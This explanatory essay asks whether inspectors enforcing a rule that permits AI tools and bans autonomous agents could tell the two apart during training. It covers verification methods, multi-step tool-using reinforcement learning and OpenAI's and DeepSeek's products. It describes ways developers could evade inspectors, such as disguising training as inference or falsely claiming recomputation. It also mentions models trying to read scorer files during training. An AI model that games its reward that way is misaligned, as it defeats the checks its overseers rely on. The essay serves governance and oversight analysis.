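# Tool training and agent training in frontier AI: can an inspector still tell them apart?

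## Tools, agents and what an inspector would have to see

In AI policy, a *tool* is an AI system that does a bounded piece of work on request and leaves further decisions to a person. An *agent* is one that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions with little human intervention. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to permit tools and prohibit agents that are both general and autonomous, because they think people can keep control of tools but probably not of such agents. A law or treaty that does this is a *tools-only rule*.

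An obvious time to check that developers obey such a rule is during training, before there is a finished system to run, copy or steal. Between 2024 and 2026, though, developers came to train chat products, reasoning models and coding assistants much as they train agents. The model works through a task in many steps, calls outside software, and is rewarded for the result. An inspector who watches this training may be unable to tell whether it will produce a tool or an agent. How serious this problem is depends partly on how tools are distinguished from agents, and the people who proposed a distinction did not all define it the same way.

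### From one instruction to three properties

The distinction goes back to Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky helped to run GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and he was explaining why he would not recommend one that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. Among his complaints was that its staff took for granted that a very powerful AI must be an agent. His counter-example was Google Maps. The program considers many routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The user can take the route, change the settings or ignore the whole thing. Nothing in the program drives the car. (LessWrong, the forum where he published the essay, credits him with the term "tool AI".)

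Karnofsky also illustrated the difference with two short programs. Both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including A's likely results and which other actions scored well, while the agent executes A. The programs differ only in this last step, so programmers can choose either version wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows it. He believed they could do so with nearly all the software of the day. IBM's Watson, for example, had spoken its answers aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but the same program could instead list its candidate answers with a score beside each. He said he was less sure that intelligence in general must work by scoring options before acting on any of them.

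Under Karnofsky's distinction, an inspector would only need to read the source code and look for the execute step. This fits today's systems badly, because a modern model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers and nobody can point to the ones that amount to "execute". The data set, D, is also no longer fixed. Critics had told Karnofsky that a tool must gather data before it can score anything, and that gathering data is already a kind of acting. He replied that a tool takes D as given, perhaps with a few safe look-ups that its makers have fixed in advance, and otherwise recommends to its user what to collect next. A current research assistant searches, reads, decides what to search for next, and only then answers, so it takes many actions during the step that was supposed to be pure calculation.

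Eliezer Yudkowsky replied for the charity in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), where he recast the proposal as a non-self-modifying "planning Oracle". According to LessWrong's summary, he argued that a tool AI would run into similar difficulties of specification and safety. The debate was about whether tools would be safe, though Karnofsky also touched on enforcement. Some people had told him that teams racing for power would build agents anyway, and he answered that this called for security measures to stop people from launching them. It is harder to decide what inspectors should look for.

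In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, replaced the single instruction with three properties. He describes a system by its autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at tasks). He wants governments to block systems that are high in all three, a combination that so far only humans possess. An auction-bidding bot is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable, so he would allow it. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay, he would also allow smart and general but passive "oracles", narrow superhuman systems, and general systems at roughly human level, provided that people keep meaningful control. By control he means that people take the key decisions themselves and that, where a system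 acts alone, its makers can estimate the chance of something going wrong and justify the estimate.

Autonomy in this scheme is a matter of degree. Aguirre counts advanced coding assistants, AI-powered research tools and "competent but narrow and controllable agents" as Tool AI. Yet he cites OpenAI's Deep Research, which does multi-step research on the web, as a strong move toward the autonomous general agents he wants to stop. He also says that general AI had stayed tool-like until then largely because the systems were not competent enough for anyone to trust them with complex actions. If he is right, a developer who makes a general AI tool better at its job moves it toward becoming such an agent, even without deciding to build one.

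### The tiers, and the test for strong autonomy

The nearest thing to a legal text is the Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools*, published on 6 February 2025, a month before Aguirre's essay. The Institute sorts AI systems into five risk tiers, mostly by how many of the three properties a system has to a high degree, and sets separate duties for training and deployment. Computation in the top tier is measured in FLOP, or elementary arithmetic operations.

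| Tier | What puts a system there | Duty for training | Duty for deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | None | None |
| 1 | Strong in one of them | None | Safety audits by national authorities |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority | The authority approves an assessment that bounds the risk of major harm |
| 3 | Strong in all three | The authority approves a safety and security plan in advance | The authority certifies a formal proof that the system meets its specifications, including a kill-switch that nobody can remove |
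| 4 | Over 10²⁷ FLOP in training, or over 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap |

The Future of Life Institute's tiers do not strictly prohibit agents. Tier 3 is open to any developer who can prove mathematically that the system is controllable and will never resist being turned off. Nobody can yet prove that of a large neural network, so for now Tier 3 amounts to a prohibition. The Institute itself hopes to get such proofs for a different kind of software, which AI systems would write in a form that people can verify. Tier 4 is an outright prohibition, but it depends only on the amount of computation, so it would apply to an enormous passive chatbot as well as to an agent.

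Much then depends on the word "strong". Under the Institute's test, a system has strong autonomy if it can "perform many-step tasks and/or take complex real-world actions" and do so "without significant human oversight or intervention". The examples are autonomous vehicles, robots and financial trading bots. The non-examples are image classifiers and GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023. These are easy cases, because cars and trading bots are narrow and GPT-4 at its release mostly wrote text. Neither list includes anything like the hard case, a general model with a web browser and a code interpreter. The Institute did classify one system near the border, OpenAI's reasoning model o3. It put o3 in Tier 2, as general and expert-level but not autonomous, about ten weeks before OpenAI put the full model on general release with software it had trained the model to use.

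In an appendix, Aguirre also counts a system as strongly autonomous if it "can easily be made to perform" such tasks. His draft liability rules similarly treat an AI as "passive" only if it would remain very limited in what it can do alone "even under modest modification". The appendix's wording closes a loophole, because a *scaffold* can make an agent of sorts out of a model that only writes text. A scaffold is ordinary code that feeds a model its results and asks for the next action in a loop. The wording also makes GPT-4 a doubtful example of a system that fails the test, since Aguirre notes that wrappers can turn language models into agents. An inspector who applies this version has to judge both what a system can do now and what it could easily be made to do.

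The more serious gap is that the developer of a Tier 3 system needs approval before training, when there is no finished system to test for autonomy. A leading developer's new flagship model will almost certainly have the other two properties, generality and the ability to match experts across many tasks. Whether the developer must wait for approval or only register the run therefore depends on autonomy, which somebody has to predict from the training plan. The computation cap avoids this problem because developers can estimate the size of a run in advance. Aguirre gives reason to expect poor predictions of autonomy, noting that GPT-4's trainers set out to make it generate text accurately and ended up with many capabilities they had neither predicted nor intended. The deployment duties exist so that a regulator can test the model after training, but by then a developer who only had to register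 the run has already trained the model without approval.

### How developers train a model

Developers begin with *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. The model is a neural network with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. The training program compares the model's guess about the next word or word fragment in a passage with the real one, adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Aguirre puts the computation behind models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini at about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. The models become general because the text is the product of many different tasks, which a model must in effect learn in order to predict the text well. Pretraining can be identical for a future chatbot and a future agent.

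*Post-training* is everything developers do to the model afterwards to make it useful. They give it examples of good answers to imitate, collect judgements about which of two answers is better, and teach it what to refuse. They also teach it to make *tool calls*, which are requests to outside software such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a browser. (Here "tool" means the outside software, not the kind of AI that a tools-only rule permits.) If the training of a permitted tool differs at any stage from that of a prohibited agent, it probably differs in post-training.

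Much of post-training is now *reinforcement learning*, or RL. The model tries a task, and then a program or another model scores the attempt. Training makes whatever scored well more likely, so nobody has to demonstrate the right method. An *environment* consists of the task, the software the model acts on and the scorer. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, including all the model's text, its tool calls and what the software returned. In the simplest case, a rollout is a single answer to a single question. In *multi-step tool-using RL*, the model calls software several times within one rollout and the score depends on the outcome, such as whether a program the model has repaired now passes its tests. Training must then spread one final score over many earlier steps. This gives the model practice in choosing actions toward a result, which is hard to describe without the vocabulary of agency.

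### Separating features, false alarms and misses

A *separating feature* is a property of training that an inspector can observe, present when developers train prohibited agents and absent when they train permitted tools. A test based on an imperfect feature can produce a *false alarm*, marking a permitted tool as a prohibited agent, or a *miss*, passing a prohibited agent as a permitted tool. An inspector can easily eliminate either error by ignoring the other. For example, stopping every training run prevents all misses but also blocks the tools that the rule was meant to protect.

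A test that is right 90% of the time can still stop more permitted tools than prohibited agents. Suppose that inspectors review 200 large training runs in a year, that 10 of them would produce prohibited agents, and that the test misclassifies 10% of agents and 10% of tools. It would catch 9 agents and miss one, but it would also stop 19 of the 190 permitted tools, so about two-thirds of the stop orders would go to developers who had done nothing wrong. Whether this is tolerable depends on the stakes. Someone who thinks a single uncontrolled agent could be a catastrophe will mind the one miss far more than the 19 mistaken stop orders.

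A feature must also distinguish agent training from tool training when the developer knows an inspector is looking for it. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), warn against assuming that a determined state could use only the method companies now use to save money. By the same reasoning, an inspector can't rely on a feature that is merely a habit. If agent developers prefer long tasks but could get nearly the same agent from short ones, they could switch to short tasks as soon as the rule came into force, and task length would no longer separate tools from agents.

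### What each level of access could establish

An inspector might have to rely on *outside signs*, such as the number of chips, their power draw and the traffic between them. With more cooperation, the inspector would also get a *declared recipe*, the developer's account of the data, environments and settings. With *full access*, the inspector would see the code and logs, including rollouts. Scher and Thiergart have surveyed what verifiers could do with each kind of access. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers the same ground. Both surveys assume the hard case, in which a state is trying to cheat.

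Outside signs can at best reveal whether a building full of chips is training a large model at all. Scher and Thiergart doubt even that if the inspector relies on measurements like power draw, since a state could slow its training by 20 per cent to make it look like inference (the running of a finished model) and could easily accept the delay. They are more confident in a physical restriction. If the chips are put in pods of, say, 128, with fast links inside each pod and slow ones between pods, they can serve text to users but cannot swap data between pods fast enough to train a large model together. Existing equipment, cameras and site visits would probably be enough for this. These methods separate training from inference, but a tools-only rule requires an inspector to tell one kind of training from another. Scher and Thiergart expect measurements like power draw to reveal little about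 a model's data or architecture. RL may make even training and inference hard to tell apart, because producing rollouts is itself inference.

An inspector could learn much more if the developer declared its training recipe. The developer would keep a transcript of the run, with saved copies of the model, the data, the settings and the random seed. A verifier would then re-run selected segments in a data centre that both sides trust and check whether the results match. Scher and Thiergart think that, after one to five years of development, this could confirm practically every property of a training run while keeping the details secret, but they call the trusted data centre "a tall order". Chips also often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run declared at 10²⁵ operations may have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵. A dishonest developer could falsely claim such repetition and use the extra operations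 for other work.

Full access needs the least new technology, since inspectors can read the code, and a government could have it soonest if the other side agreed. The obstacle is getting that agreement. Scher and Thiergart can imagine futures in which model weights and code are as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. Their survey is mainly about pretraining, and they use its size as a rough proxy for danger. They also expect substantial danger from post-training, and say that agreements may have to address it later.

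Baker and colleagues are more optimistic about the means of verification. They describe six largely independent layers: security features inside the chips, taps on the connections between chips, analog sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. They conclude that, with enough research, states could verify compliance with any rule on large-scale AI that can be written as measurable properties of models, data and code. A tools-only rule has trouble meeting that condition. Baker and colleagues treat the writing of such rules as an open problem, and suggest that governments may need conservative thresholds where a rule cannot identify its target precisely, which in practice means accepting false alarms. Their methods also cover only work on the scale of thousands of high-end chips for several months. A verifier might be able to confirm compliance with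 a rule about 90 per cent of a model's training data but not with a rule about all of it, so the data that makes the model an agent would go undetected if it fit into the remaining tenth.

### The argument

A good deal of this machinery exists to catch lies. With a tools-only rule the developer may have no need to lie, because a complete and truthful account of the training might fit a permitted research assistant and a prohibited agent equally well. Spelled out, the argument runs:

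1. A tools-only rule that inspectors enforce at the training stage needs a separating feature.
2. Developers train permitted tools by multi-step tool-using RL.
3. Developers train prohibited agents by multi-step tool-using RL.
4. Nothing else that an inspector can observe in training differs reliably between them.

Therefore training cannot show an inspector which of the two a developer is building.

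The conclusion follows from premises 2, 3 and 4. Premise 1 is why the conclusion matters, and it is close to true by definition, since an inspector with nothing to look for cannot enforce much. People can dispute the assumption that a government would inspect training at all. It could instead test finished systems, or cap computation as the Future of Life Institute does in Tier 4.

Premise 2 is a factual claim, but whether it holds depends on which tools are permitted. Developers can build an image classifier without multi-step tool-using RL. The same is true of AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts protein structures, which the Institute puts in Tier 1. A government that permitted only such systems could reject premise 2 and keep a visible line between tool training and agent training, but it would have to give up many of the coding assistants and research tools that Aguirre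 wants to keep.

Premise 3 is the least contested as a description of what the large developers do. It has exceptions, since people can build an agent around a model that never had such training, and an inspector could miss any of these agents.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which is also the easiest premise to challenge. It is the claim that no feature reliably separates the two kinds of training. One good separating feature would refute it, while no number of failed candidates can prove it. It is easy to think of candidates, such as the length of the training tasks, their breadth, the kind of reward, or the limits that some developers have already set on their own training. The word "reliably" is also open to dispute, because a feature that is sometimes wrong might still be useful if it raises few false alarms and a developer who wants an agent cannot easily train around it.

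## How a model is trained through many steps with tools

Any feature that separates tool training from agent training must appear somewhere in the training procedure. Suppose a developer wants to train a model to fix software bugs. The model receives a bug report and a copy of the program's files. It can reason in text or issue a command that searches the files, edits them or runs the program, and it reads the output of each command before choosing the next. When the model stops, a scorer checks whether the program now works.

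### States, actions and rewards

*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version for maths problems that a model solves with a Python interpreter. At each turn, the *state* consists of the problem, everything the model and the software have written so far, and the contents of the *sandbox*, a computing environment where the model's code can run without affecting anything outside it. The *action* is whatever the model writes next, either reasoning in words or code to run. If the model writes code, the sandbox runs it and returns an *observation*, such as a printed result or an error message. The action and any observation join the history, which gives the next state.

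The rollout ends when the model gives a final answer or uses up its turns. A scorer then gives the whole rollout a single number, the *reward*. The reward is often 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else, as in *UnifiedPlayers* (Liao, Zhao and Cao, 2026).

Training looks for the weights, θ, that make the expected reward as high as possible:

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)]

Here x is a task from the training set, y is a rollout by the model on that task, and r is the reward. E is the average over the tasks and over the randomness in the model's choices. The formula has no term for tools or the number of steps. Cheng and colleagues treat a model without tools as the special case in which code actions are not allowed, so y consists entirely of the model's own text.

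### Chat training as the one-step case

The classic way to train a chat model starts with people comparing pairs of answers. The developer trains a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and then uses its predictions as the reward. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey of over five hundred works, write this method and agent training in the same notation. Their general objective adds up the rewards from T steps:

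J(θ) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …]

The s terms are states, the a terms are actions, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count slightly less. In classic chat training, the state is one prompt, the action is the complete reply, and then the episode ends. T is therefore 1, leaving only the first term, E[r(a)], which is the expected score of a single reply.

Zhang and colleagues still call the change from single-step to multi-step training a paradigm shift, because an agent sees only part of its surroundings, changes them by acting, and has to plan. These reasons are right about what the model must learn, but they help an inspector less, because a developer can raise the number of steps, T, from 1 to 2 to 100 without reaching a point where the mathematics changes. *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) accordingly presents its multi-step stage, which covers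 coding, tool use and search, as an extension of scoring single responses.

Even the number of steps depends partly on how one counts. The update adjusts the probabilities of individual *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a model writes one at a time. A one-step chat reply contains hundreds of tokens, and the update treats them the same way as the tokens of a long rollout.

### One update, worked through

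A common method for the update is *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and GRPO compares each attempt's score with the others. The developer therefore doesn't have to train another model to estimate what score to expect.

Suppose the model makes four attempts at one bug, and the program's tests pass after the first and fourth. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, so their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives *advantages* of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training raises the probability of the tokens the model wrote in attempts 1 and 4, and lowers the probability of those it wrote in attempts 2 and 3.

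If only one attempt had passed, its advantage would have been +1.73 and each of the others would have had −0.58, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all four had passed, or all four had failed, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from that bug. Developers therefore want tasks that the model solves some of the time.

GRPO also limits how far one batch of attempts can move the model. If the limit is 20% and a token had a 30% chance when the model wrote it, there is no further gain from raising that chance above 36% after a successful attempt or lowering it below 24% after a failed one. Many developers penalize the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

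A rollout contains a lot of text that the model did not write. Suppose attempt 1 is 9,000 tokens long, and 7,000 of them are file contents and test output. *VerlTool* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains that including this text in the update can make training unstable, so developers usually *mask* it, which means leaving it out of the calculation. The update then uses only the model's own 2,000 tokens, which all share the advantage of +1. If the model used 500 of them on a false lead before it found the bug, the false lead becomes more likely too. Developers rely on false leads turning up more often in failed attempts, so that the effect cancels out over many rollouts.

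### The same loop on four tasks

Luo, Yang and colleagues at Salesforce (2026) provide the cleanest comparison in *MCP-Universe RL*. They built a framework on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from Anthropic for connecting models to outside software. To train on a new kind of task, the user writes a short task file that names the software the model may call, the instruction and the scorer. Tasks that change something, such as a code repository, also need directions for building a fresh copy. The team used the framework to train the same open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, in three separate runs on bug repair, web research and everyday errands. Other projects supply the maths problem and the browser.

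For a maths problem, the model writes some reasoning and a piece of code, the interpreter runs the code, and the model continues from the result. *AgentMath* (2025) uses GRPO on this loop and masks the interpreter's output. The scorer only has to compare the final answer with the correct one.

A *repository bug* comes with the complaint, the repository before the repair, and tests. Luo and colleagues gave their model a single shell, a program that accepts typed commands, and ran hidden tests in the same container where the model had worked. *Sandman* (2026), on a sandbox service for production training, describes a more careful method in which the trainer extracts the model's changes and applies them in a separate sandbox before running the tests. This way, nothing else the model altered in the first sandbox can affect the result.

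A *research answer* is harder to score. Luo and colleagues chose questions with short answers that a judge model could compare with a reference. *DR Tulu* (2025) covers the long, cited reports that users of research assistants want. At each step, its model can think, call a search tool, cite or answer, and the run ends when it answers. A judge checks the report against a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria. Suppose a rubric gives 3 points for identifying the right cause, 2 for explaining a disputed figure, and −1 for padding. A padded report that identifies the right cause but doesn't explain the figure scores (3 − 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.4. GRPO handles these fractional scores just as it handles passes and failures. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) adds smaller rewards for format, citation quality and doing enough searching.

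For an *errand*, Luo and colleagues used simulated shops, banks and customer databases, which the model operated through tool calls. A program then queried the database to check, for example, whether it contained the order. *OpenWebRL* (2026) moves this kind of work into a browser on live websites. It starts with about 400 example rollouts and uses 2,200 tasks for RL. A developer can't query a real shop's database, so the scorer judges success from the rollout.

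| Task | Task file | Permitted software | Step limit | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problem | Problem and correct answer | Python interpreter | 128 tool calls (Cheng and colleagues) | Compares the final answer by rule, with a model as backup |
| Repository bug | Bug report, repository, hidden tests | One shell | 100 turns (Luo and colleagues) | Runs the tests |
| Research answer | Question, with a reference answer or a rubric | Web search and page reader | 40 turns (Luo and colleagues) | Judge model |
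| Errand | Instruction and starting state of the application | The application's own tools, or a browser | 40 turns with application tools (Luo and colleagues) | Database query, or a judgement of the whole rollout |

The rest of the system changes much less. Luo and colleagues used GRPO with eight rollouts per task, the same learning rate, and a reward of 1 or 0 in all three of their runs. The same software started the environments, produced the rollouts and updated the weights. The program that updated the weights received tokens, a mask and a reward, with no separate instructions for each kind of task. Luo and colleagues say they changed only the task specification. This slightly overstates it, because their bug fixer also had a different prompt format and a higher turn limit, but an inspector would learn little from either difference. Jiang and colleagues trained on six kinds of task in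 one framework, from maths to web browsing, and a developer can add new software to it with a short Python file.

The differences that do appear don't correspond closely to the distinction between tools and agents. During training, the average response of Luo and colleagues' research model grew from under 3,000 tokens to about 40,000, and that of the bug fixer grew from 13,000 to 33,000. The errand model, which moved money and placed orders, reached only a little over 5,000. An inspector who went by length would have suspected the research model most.

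### A recipe from supervised examples to RL

A developer rarely applies RL to a model that has never used the software. Cheng and colleagues started with two Qwen3 models that were already good at mathematics, one with 4 billion weights and one with 30 billion. When given a Python interpreter, the models hardly ever called it over 400 rollouts, and they solved fewer problems than they had without it. The fix is to begin with supervised training, decide when to end it, and then apply RL.

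In the supervised stage, the models imitated rollouts from a stronger model. Cheng and colleagues had two candidate teachers with almost equal accuracy and picked the one that wrote short pieces of code and called the interpreter often, because a small model could copy that style more easily than long, self-contained programs. They favoured problems on which the teacher did much better with the interpreter than without it, and dropped any example over 16,000 tokens.

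The training data also had to include examples with no code. When the 4-billion-weight model was trained only on rollouts with code, its accuracy without the interpreter fell from 54.3% to 34.1% on a set of hard competition problems. It had learned to write programs, and when it couldn't run them, it made up the output and reasoned from that. In one case it repeated almost the same line of code over 1,500 times until it ran out of space. Adding ordinary text solutions raised accuracy to 49.0%.

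The stopping point mattered a great deal. Early on, the 30-billion-weight model copied the form of the teacher's tool calls and made many useless ones. It then learned to use the results, and later began to pick up the teacher's quirks, such as the length of its answers. Cheng and colleagues started RL from copies saved after 1, 8 and 16 passes through the examples, and only the copy from pass 8 trained stably. The copy from pass 16 collapsed, even though it had scored higher than the pass 8 copy before RL. They therefore recommend choosing a copy by response length and by how often at least one of several attempts succeeds, rather than by average score alone.

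For the RL stage, Cheng and colleagues gathered about 20,000 competition problems and puzzles. They removed those without an answer that software could check and those that a strong model solved in at least six of eight tries, which left 4,325. Each problem appeared both with and without the interpreter. The models ran on 64 high-end chips and made eight attempts per problem, each with up to 128 tool calls and about 65,000 tokens. They were trained with GSPO, a close relative of GRPO. Cheng and colleagues gave no bonus for calling the interpreter, because such a bonus is hard to tune and a model can learn to collect it with pointless calls. Instead, they relied on the problems being hard enough that the model would need the interpreter.

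Almost everyone would call the resulting maths solver a tool, yet its step limit was higher than the 100 turns Luo and colleagues allowed their bug fixer.

### Why training collapses, and what steadies it

Multi-step training often collapses. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion weights, on 300 tasks that required several tool calls. With RL alone, the smaller model's performance abruptly dropped to near zero. The larger model was less unstable but improved little.

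The cause was a few control tokens, the markers that show where a tool call begins or where the model's turn ends. RL made some of these far too likely. Stray markers began to appear in ordinary sentences, and eventually the model produced little except a marker opening a tool call followed immediately by one ending its turn. The model still did fairly well when Hao and colleagues tested it with a different format for tool calls, so they conclude that the collapse in output structure was hiding an ability the model still had.

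Long rollouts are more likely to fail because of a garbled tool call. If a model garbles 1% of its tool calls and any garbled call ruins the attempt, a task with one call fails for this reason 1% of the time, and a task with 50 calls about 39% of the time.

The main remedy Hao and colleagues found was supervised examples. Training on examples of tool use before RL made the smaller model's training smooth. The larger model could still collapse, but only after reaching a much higher level. They also tried alternating supervised training with RL. In one version, they showed the model the correct solution whenever all its attempts at a task failed, because GRPO gives it nothing to learn from in that case. Alternating made training more stable, but the models did worse on tests with unfamiliar formats or content. These results may not carry over to the largest developers, because the models were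 so small and the tasks so few.

Cheng and colleagues found a different source of instability in larger models. To save time, developers often split a batch of rollouts into parts and update the model after each one, so by the last part the model differs slightly from the one that produced the rollouts. Text from outside software makes this worse, because the model has to continue from passages it would never have written. Training collapsed with four updates per batch, and a single update on fresh rollouts prevented the collapse. For models that send each token through only some of their internal parts, training became steadier still when the update reused the parts chosen during the rollout.

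These remedies would not help an inspector distinguish a research assistant that is a tool from an agent that runs errands, because both need them. But they give developers a reason to keep detailed records, which the inspector could ask to see.

### What a run leaves for an inspector to see

| Trace | What might differ when the product is an agent | Least access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Text generation | The balance between writing text and reading what software returned | Outside signs |
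| Sandboxes | How many run at once, and for how long | Outside signs or a site visit |
| Code and settings | Step limits and maximum lengths | Declared recipe |
| Environments | The length and variety of tasks, and the permitted software | Declared recipe |
| Scorers | Whether they check an answer or a change in the world | Declared recipe |
| Logs | What the model did, step by step | Full access |

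RL can look like inference from outside because it spends most of its time generating text. *VenusRL* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which producing rollouts took more than 70% of the time. In *CUA-Gym* (2026), which trains models to operate a computer, one run used 192 chips for about five days, and the part of the system that updates the weights spent much of that time waiting. The kind of work the chips do may reveal more. *RollArt* (2025) reports that tasks with a few turns and long reasoning load the chips mainly with writing text, while tasks with many turns load them mainly with reading it. An inspector could use that difference to estimate how many turns a rollout has, but not what the turns are for.

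Sandboxes need ordinary processors and memory as well as AI chips, so a large bank of them is a physical sign of tool-using RL. A small research run may need only 128 at a time, as in *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026). *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), which describes the Chinese developer DeepSeek's platform, reports single jobs that request up to 32,000. Training on single chat replies needs no sandboxes, but training a maths solver with an interpreter does, so an inspector who treated every sandbox as evidence of an agent would raise many false alarms.

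The environments and scorers are the most informative part of a declared recipe, because Luo and colleagues' runs differed most in these. In *Adaptation of Agentic AI*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) distinguish rewards that come from running a tool call, such as whether the code worked, from rewards that come from judging the model's final output. An inspector can tell which kind a run used by reading the scorer's code. Developers may already have a usable inventory of their environments. In *Train What You Deploy* (2026), the developers of a production coding model tested 14,601 environments before training, recorded which were faulty, and kept a fixed description of the run next to its logs.

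Logs contain the most detail, and some developers already search them for misbehaviour. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes audits every one to three days, each covering 10,000 to 100,000 rollouts from 147 environments. The records hold every tool result, reward and error, and the auditors look for signs of cheating, such as attempts to read the scorer's files. An inspector could use the same methods but would have to ask for the right record. According to *Rufus-Air* (2026), which documents an open training recipe, training uses the stored tokens, and the readable transcript is only a copy for people to read.

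*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that lets outsiders verify how a developer has used its chips. It suggests that verifiable training records could in principle show whether a model's training included RL, but that this fact alone may not be very useful. RL can be used to train a chat model on single replies as well as an agent on multi-step tasks.

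## How chat, reasoning, coding and agent products came to share one training process

In 2023, premise 2 would have been false of the main chat products. Developers trained chat models on single replies, with very little multi-step work, and people who wanted an agent put a scaffold around the finished model. Auto-GPT, popular that spring, was one such scaffold around GPT-4. An inspector who found a large training run full of multi-step tasks and outside software could reasonably have suspected that the developer was building something other than a chatbot.

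Over the next three years, OpenAI and DeepSeek brought that kind of training into products people use as ordinary assistants. Their announcements and technical reports record many of the steps and one partial reversal.

### Reasoning models came first

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. A reasoning model writes a long *chain of thought* before it answers. In a system card for later models in the series, OpenAI says it trains them with large-scale RL on these chains of thought. People still used o1 mostly like earlier chat models, asking it a question and reading the answer. But the training now taught the model to work toward a result over a long stretch of its own text.

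DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, and its report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), shows more clearly how chat and reasoning fit together. The company had already pretrained a base model with 671 billion weights on web pages and e-books and turned it into a chat model called DeepSeek-V3. It then trained R1 from the same base model, reusing examples from the chat model's supervised training for material that didn't call for reasoning. R1-Zero, an experimental model trained without a reward for keeping to one language, mixed languages. DeepSeek thinks the cause may be that the base model was trained mostly on Chinese and English. A model that reasons well can evidently still be awkward to talk to, so a developer who wants to sell it as an assistant has a reason to combine the two kinds of training.

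### OpenAI adds outside software

OpenAI launched deep research on 2 February 2025 as a feature of ChatGPT. It answers a user's question by searching and reading websites for 5 to 30 minutes, then returns a report with citations. At launch it ran on a version of o3, a reasoning model OpenAI had not yet released. According to *Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI trained it on real-world tasks that required a browser and Python, "using the same reinforcement learning methods behind OpenAI o1", an earlier reasoning model.

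According to OpenAI's *Deep research* system card, the model learned from this training to search, click, scroll, interpret files, run Python in a sandbox, and combine what it found on many websites. Some training tasks had a known answer, while others were open-ended and came with a rubric. Another reasoning model graded the attempts. OpenAI also reused safety data from o1's training and added new data about browsing.

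Deep research is hard to classify under a tools-only rule. OpenAI called it an agent that can do work independently, and a regulator who looked at the process would probably agree, since it takes many steps without supervision. But it performs one bounded task and the user decides what to do with the report, so a regulator who looked at the output might call it a tool.

The full o3 came out on 16 April 2025 with a smaller model, o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) said it had used RL to train both models to use tools, teaching them "not just how to use tools, but to reason about when to use ...". It also said it had increased training compute by another factor of ten in developing o3. Its example is a user who asks how California's energy use this summer will compare with last year's. The model can look up data from utilities, write a forecast in Python, draw a graph and explain the result, and it can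 search again if the first search finds too little. It usually answers in under a minute. This is an ordinary use of a chat product, and people without a subscription could try o4-mini by selecting "Think" before sending a question.

A month later OpenAI released Codex, which it sells as a software engineering agent. Its model, codex-1, is another version of o3. OpenAI trained it by RL on real coding tasks in a variety of environments, so that it could "iteratively run tests until it receives a passing result" (*Introducing Codex*, 2025). Codex works on a task for 1 to 30 minutes in a sandbox with a copy of the user's code, and a user can start many tasks at once. OpenAI advised users to check all the code before using it. At launch Codex had no internet access while it worked. On 3 June OpenAI began letting users turn access on, and its notice of the change mentions no new training. An inspector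 who relied on the original restriction would have had to watch for changes to the product as well as to the training.

Comparing o3 and codex-1 is a useful test of premises 2 and 3. Many people use o3 to answer questions, and a tools-only rule that permits capable assistants would probably permit it. Engineers give codex-1 a job and leave it to work alone. But codex-1 is a version of o3, and both used outside software during RL.

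The products then began to merge. In February 2025, OpenAI said it wanted to combine deep research's ability to investigate with the ability of Operator, an earlier agent, to take actions on the web. On 17 July it gave deep research a visual browser as part of a new "agent mode" in ChatGPT. By September it had GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* describes as equally good at quick interactive sessions and at long tasks it carries out alone. OpenAI thus offers one model for two uses. It is close to the usual idea of a tool when a programmer reviews each small change, and close to the usual idea of an agent when it works alone.

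### Which o3 did the Institute classify?

In February 2025 the Future of Life Institute put o3 in its second risk tier, which implies that the model was not strongly autonomous. The o3 that OpenAI released in April had learned to choose its own tool calls and chain them together. There was more than one version of o3, so this difference doesn't show that the Institute misjudged the model or that the same model became strongly autonomous in the meantime.

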